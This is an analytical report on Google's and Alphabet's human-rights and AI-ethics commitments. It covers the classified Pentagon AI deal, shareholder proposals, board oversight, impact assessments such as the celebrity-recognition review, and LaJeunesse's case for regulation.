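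A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the same terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

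The legal experts who spoke to Nolan mostly agreed with Turner. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that OpenAI's Pentagon contract seemed to include a guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not, though he cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its text. The word "lawful" adds little protection, because current US law lets agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance in practice. Unless the classified parts of the contract contain something stronger, the only limits on Google's technology are those the law requires and the Pentagon chooses to observe.

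The staff letter asked Pichai to refuse, warning that the military could use Google's AI in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways," as Developments Today's *A classified AI deal raises new questions about control and oversight* reports. News of the agreement came less than a day later. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan anonymously that the letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, and that many colleagues did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating one.

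The 2018 Principles might not have prevented the agreement. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have argued that its principal purpose was not to injure anyone. The surveillance ban would have been harder to get around because it applied to technology that gathers or uses information for surveillance, whatever its principal purpose. At the least, Google would have had to explain how it could keep that promise without knowing or controlling what the Pentagon was doing.

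Google's internal review can still stop a military project. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that the withdrawal followed an ethics review. The purpose of a drone swarm is fairly obvious, but the employees who build Gemini cannot see what the military is using it for on a classified network.

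## Whether human-rights commitments make a company more accountable than ethics principles

Google could delete its bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025 because it had written them itself. Years earlier, Brett Solomon of Access Now, a group that campaigns for an open internet, had found it alarming that technology companies invoked ethics as a way to govern AI. "Ethics are subjective and it depends upon the company," he said in the Post's story, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

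A company with its own ethics principles also decides what they mean and can change them when they get in the way, but it cannot change the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The UN Guiding Principles add procedures, such as due diligence and remedy, that the company did not design. If it publicly commits to both, outsiders can compare its conduct with texts it does not control. *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights* (Saslow and Lorenz, 2019) similarly argued that the focus on ethical AI was failing to deal with problems such as privacy and discrimination. ARTICLE 19's *Governance with teeth* (2019) also argued for moving from ethics initiatives to an approach based on human rights.

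LaJeunesse's own claim was narrower. He wanted a public promise mainly so that his team could cite it in arguments inside Google. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told the Post that it was "not enough to just say we believe in human rights," and that people like LaJeunesse needed the support of senior leaders. This is a problem for LaJeunesse's plan, because a team with its leaders' support has much less need of a public promise to help it win arguments.

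### How different the two kinds of promise are

The contrast between ethics and human rights is less sharp than Solomon suggested. The UN Guiding Principles are voluntary too, so a company can endorse them and do little. The AI Principles already mentioned human rights in 2018. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *Notice of 2020 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2020) that reviews under the AI Principles included human rights due diligence, with impact assessments "as appropriate."

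The AI Principles also gave employees some of the leverage LaJeunesse wanted. Human Rights Watch noted in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* that workers could at least cite the principles when they objected to a project. It concluded from the 2025 revision that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law, and this applies equally to a voluntary commitment to human rights.

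Human-rights standards still have an advantage when people disagree about what a promise means. Courts and UN bodies have spent decades interpreting the rights to privacy and free expression, so a critic who thinks Google has misread them can cite an authority other than Google. No one outside the company has the authority to define "appropriate human oversight." Human-rights commitments therefore make it easier to show that a company has broken its word, but they do not create a penalty for doing so.

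### The liability question

Walker's worry about liability, as LaJeunesse described it, could have been about two risks. A public commitment might lead to claims that Google had deceived people, and due diligence might produce documents showing that Google knew about an abuse and went ahead.

The risk of deception claims is real but modest. *Human Rights Due Diligence* (Sherman and Lehr, 2010) discusses a suit against Nike under California's consumer protection law for exaggerating its success in ending labor abuses among its suppliers. Nike settled for $1.5 million. Few similar suits followed, and the two lawyers advised companies to limit the risk by making only statements they could prove. Google faced a deception claim over privacy, and in 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. Both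 sums are small for a company of Google's size.

The risk is also much lower for a vague promise than for a precise one. A suit over a statement that Google is "committed to respecting" human rights would be hard to win, because the plaintiff would have to show that the commitment was false. But if Google said that it assessed every major launch, one missed launch would prove the statement false.

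Google soon accepted the vaguer kind of commitment. By April 2020, a year after LaJeunesse left, Alphabet was telling shareholders that Google was committed to respecting the Universal Declaration and upholding the UN Guiding Principles. The liability risk was evidently too small to stop Google from making the public commitment that LaJeunesse had refused to drop from his proposal.

Sherman and Lehr argued that due diligence lowers legal risk. Much of their paper concerns the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue in US courts over serious violations of international law. Under the looser of the tests that courts had applied, plaintiffs could win by showing that the company had enough facts for a reasonable person to realize what was happening. In an ordinary negligence case, courts consider what the company should have known. Ignorance is a poor defense under either test, but evidence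 of precautions can help. The trial court ruled for the oil company Talisman Energy in a suit over crimes by the Sudanese government, noting that Talisman had repeatedly urged the government to behave better.

This reasoning assumes that a company acts on what it finds. Due diligence creates the most legal risk for a company that wants to be free to ignore the results. For example, the engineers who reviewed Dragonfly concluded that Google would struggle to resist Chinese government requests. If Google had launched the app anyway and a user had gone to prison, a plaintiff's lawyers would have wanted the engineers' report. Legal privilege can protect a company's exchanges with its lawyers, but Sherman and Lehr note that it does not cover the underlying facts.

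Their paper also describes a case about South African apartheid in which the court distinguished products that a company had tailored to support it from ordinary commodities. Dragonfly, with its blacklist and its link to phone numbers, looks like a tailored product, while standard cloud storage looks more like a commodity.

In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), the US Supreme Court largely closed the Alien Tort Statute to claims about conduct abroad, so the risk of such suits had already shrunk when LaJeunesse first went to Walker. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), the court held that general corporate decisions made in the United States were not enough to sustain a claim.

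The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines, including Google's, to assess risks to fundamental rights every year and submit to independent audits. The EU can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue for violations, so for the services the act covers, skipping the assessment is now a greater legal risk than doing it. In *Our ongoing commitment to human rights*, Google's global head of human rights listed the act among new EU laws that human rights frameworks were helping to shape (Walden, 2022).

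### The board's responsibility for human rights

In November 2019, more than 80 institutional investors representing nearly $10 trillion in assets wrote privately to Alphabet asking to discuss human rights. Alphabet refused, according to *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2020), in which the investment firm Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge argued for a shareholder proposal. The firm objected that the AI Principles were not grounded in human rights norms and did not require due diligence. It also pointed out that the human rights commitments covered Google but not Alphabet's other companies, such as Waymo and Verily.

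The resolution in *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*, from the investor coalition ICCR, which campaigns on social issues, asked Alphabet to create a new board committee. Independent directors with relevant experience would have reviewed how Alphabet's products affected human rights, going beyond what the law required. Alphabet's board replied that it and its existing committees already considered these risks, so a new committee would duplicate their work.

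The proposal failed in June 2020 with about 16% of the vote. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020) records 102 million votes for the committee and 527 million against. The result understates the proposal's support among ordinary shareholders, because Class B shares carry ten votes each. The sponsor of another proposal that year said the founders controlled over 51% of the voting power. If that figure is right and the founders sided with the board, at least a third of the other votes supported the committee.

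By the end of the year, the board had given its audit committee more oversight of several matters, including civil and human rights, according to Alphabet's (2021) statement to shareholders. The committee's new charter, quoted in Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee* (2023), listed "civil and human rights" among ten kinds of risk. This was much less than the investors had wanted, but it made named directors responsible for overseeing these rights.

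The charter in Alphabet's *Audit Committee*, which the company revised on October 22, 2025, no longer mentions human rights. On the same day, Alphabet adopted a charter for a second committee, which covers compliance and "legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" (Alphabet, *Risk and Compliance Committee*). Alphabet (2026) presented the new committee as a source of "specialized focus," although the same three directors sit on both committees.

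The new committee can discuss human rights, but its charter directs it to risks facing Alphabet. *Human rights due diligence as risk management* (2016) distinguishes a company's potential harm to people's rights from the threat that critics pose to the company's value. Severe harm to people may not threaten the company at all. For example, if a government quietly jails a dissident using data from a company's servers, the company may lose nothing.

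A 2026 shareholder proposal, published in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, complained that the charter change had left an "accountability gap" just as Alphabet was spending heavily on AI. The company answered that the full board and three of its committees share oversight of AI. ICCR (2026) granted that this might keep the board "flexible and nimble" but argued that it made responsibility harder to trace. That criticism seems fair. The charter change also weakens the claim that a company cannot rewrite its human-rights commitments, because Alphabet could change the rule that told particular directors to oversee human rights, even though it could not change the Universal Declaration.

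### Google's Human Rights Program

Google defended its decentralized approach in January 2020 but later set up a Human Rights Program. *Human Rights*, an undated company page, describes the program as "a central function" covering all Google's products. The table compares this program with the one LaJeunesse proposed.

| Part | LaJeunesse's proposed program | Google's Human Rights Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
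| Public commitment | Universal Declaration | Universal Declaration and its treaties, UN Guiding Principles, Global Network Initiative principles |
| Internal review | A place for teams to take doubtful designs | Staff advise product teams and review concerns from employees |
| Impact assessments | Mandatory for major launches and market entries | Staff manage them, but Google does not say when they are mandatory |
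| Dedicated team | Staff from functions such as supply chain, policy and compliance | A central team, with guidance from an executive council drawn from key product areas and functions |
| Board oversight | Press accounts mention none | Senior managers regularly update a board committee |
| Outside checks | Press accounts mention none beyond Google's existing membership of the Global Network Initiative | Periodic assessment through the Initiative, and consultation with outside experts |

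Google has adopted most of what LaJeunesse asked for and has gone further in some respects. The important difference is that a manager at Google can still argue that a particular launch does not need an impact assessment, a choice LaJeunesse wanted to take away. Google also does not mention any power for the program's staff to delay or stop a launch.

The outside check on Google is fairly lenient. In its fourth assessment of Google, in 2022, the Global Network Initiative found that the company was making good-faith efforts to follow the initiative's principles and had improved over time. Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge had objected in 2020 that these assessments cover only how Google handles government requests affecting privacy and free expression.

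### A celebrity-recognition tool and a Saudi data center

Google's best public example of an impact assessment is of a tool that finds famous people in video. A film studio could use it to search its archive for every scene with a given actor. Google hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to assess the tool while it was in development, and published a summary in October 2019, six months after LaJeunesse left.

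BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) identified problems that engineers might have missed. "Celebrity" has no agreed definition, so the database could include children or people who never sought attention. Fame can also make people more vulnerable to harassment, especially when combined with their politics, religion or sexuality. BSR recommended a narrow definition, a way for celebrities to opt out, and limits on who could buy the tool and what footage they could analyze. Google planned to include only people whose profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention. It would sell only to approved customers in entertainment, media and sports, who could use the tool only on professionally filmed material. Google Cloud announced the restricted list of celebrities as a safeguard when it launched the tool.

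BSR's assessment was close to what LaJeunesse had in mind, because outside specialists applied a standard that Google had not written, and the product changed. It was an easy case, since the tool did one narrow job and the intended customers were media companies. Google paid for the assessment, although BSR kept editorial control. BSR did not examine data on the tool's accuracy, and it warned that Google would have limited insight into what customers did with the tool. It suggested that media companies set up their own complaint procedures, which would mean that a celebrity harmed by misuse of the tool had to complain to the company that had misused it.

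The assessment also makes it harder to treat ethics principles and human-rights standards as alternatives, because it involved both. BSR worked with Google's AI Principles team, and Google later wrote that the assessment ensured it was following those principles. The principles gave Google a reason for the review, which BSR conducted using human-rights standards.

A single assessment before launch is less useful for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and can pass tasks to other agents. *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) reports that Marlena Wisniak, a specialist at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, thinks companies should assess agents by specific use and sector. Her organization wants assessment to continue throughout a system's life because agents change as they gain memory and tools. The launch assessments LaJeunesse wanted would have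 caught Dragonfly, but they would need follow-up to catch an agent that became dangerous a year later.

Google refused to publish the human rights assessment of its Saudi cloud region. SumOfUs (2023), a campaign group that backed a shareholder proposal on the subject, wrote that Google had given no information to any of the 39 human rights organizations that had asked about the assessment, and had not said who carried it out.

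Here the commitment to human-rights standards did help the critics. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should report formally when their operations risk severe harm to human rights. SumOfUs could cite that expectation and show that Google had not met it. The AI Principles would have helped much less because they covered only AI.

But the critics could not make Google do anything. In 2022 shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on data centers in countries with serious human rights problems. Google could still have built the data centers if the proposal had passed. It failed, although SumOfUs calculated that 57.6% of independent investors supported it, leaving out the votes of directors, officers and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive. SumOfUs tried again in 2023. Alphabet argued that its existing disclosures already met most of the proposal's requests, which is hard to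 accept when nobody outside the company could read the assessment.

Google therefore met only part of the accountability test. Outsiders knew the standard and could see that Google had not done the reporting it required. But they could not check whether the data center was safe for Saudi dissidents, and the shareholders who wanted an answer lacked the votes to get one. ICCR (2026) describes a newer request about whether Alphabet has enough control over how customers and governments use its technology in sensitive settings. The published terms suggest that Alphabet does not have enough control over use on the Pentagon's classified networks.

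### Commitments under pressure in 2025

Google already had a central Human Rights Program and a public commitment to the Universal Declaration when it dropped its AI bans in February 2025, and neither prevented the change. Walden had described the program's work in December 2022, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) still included Google's description of it in July 2025. Google has not said whether the program's staff or the executive council reviewed the change. They may have argued against it and lost, or nobody may have asked them.

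This does not prove that LaJeunesse's version would have failed too. His mandatory assessments would have applied to launches and new markets, whereas the revision was a change of policy. They might have had more effect on the Pentagon agreement, if Google had counted it as a major launch. But Google could also have removed the assessment requirement, as it did the ban.

Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that three shareholder proposals for studies of AI's risks, including one on human rights, also failed that June.

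### LaJeunesse's case for regulation

As a candidate, LaJeunesse favored regulation by law instead. Roll Call's *Maine Senate candidate has big overhaul plan for Big Tech* quotes him telling The New Yorker in early 2020 that "government regulation is the answer." His reason was that Dragonfly ended as soon as Pichai had to testify about it.

Dragonfly is an odd example of regulation, since Congress did not pass a law against it and Google's own privacy team did much to stall it. But it shows the value of making an executive answer questions in public, which Google's internal procedures had not required. Congress could ask those questions only because someone had leaked the project.

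LaJeunesse's plan for whistleblowers addressed that problem. He proposed a law to protect employees of technology companies who disclosed illegal and unethical conduct, or conduct that threatened users' rights, safety or security. The Federal Trade Commission would set up a special unit to review their claims. An employee who learned of another project like Dragonfly could go to an agency with legal powers instead of having to persuade the executives behind it. But his draft brought back the problem Solomon had raised, because a regulator would have to decide what counted as "unethical." Tying the protection to specific human rights would have made it easier to apply.

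He also wanted companies to get clear consent before storing a scan of someone's face for commercial use, and to pay larger penalties when hackers obtained users' data. These rules were narrower than a commitment to the Universal Declaration, but a regulator could have enforced them.

Alphabet's shareholders considered a voluntary version of the whistleblower idea in June 2020. The proposal asked the board to study whether the company's whistleblower protections should extend to disclosures about rights in the Universal Declaration. The board said existing policies already prohibited retaliation against employees who reported breaches of the company's human rights commitments, and the proposal won about 5% of the vote. LaJeunesse never reached the Senate to introduce his own version. Mistler reported in *Former Google Exec Ends Bid For Senate Seat* that he dropped out of the Democratic primary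 after struggling in the polls and endorsed Sara Gideon, the speaker of the Maine House.
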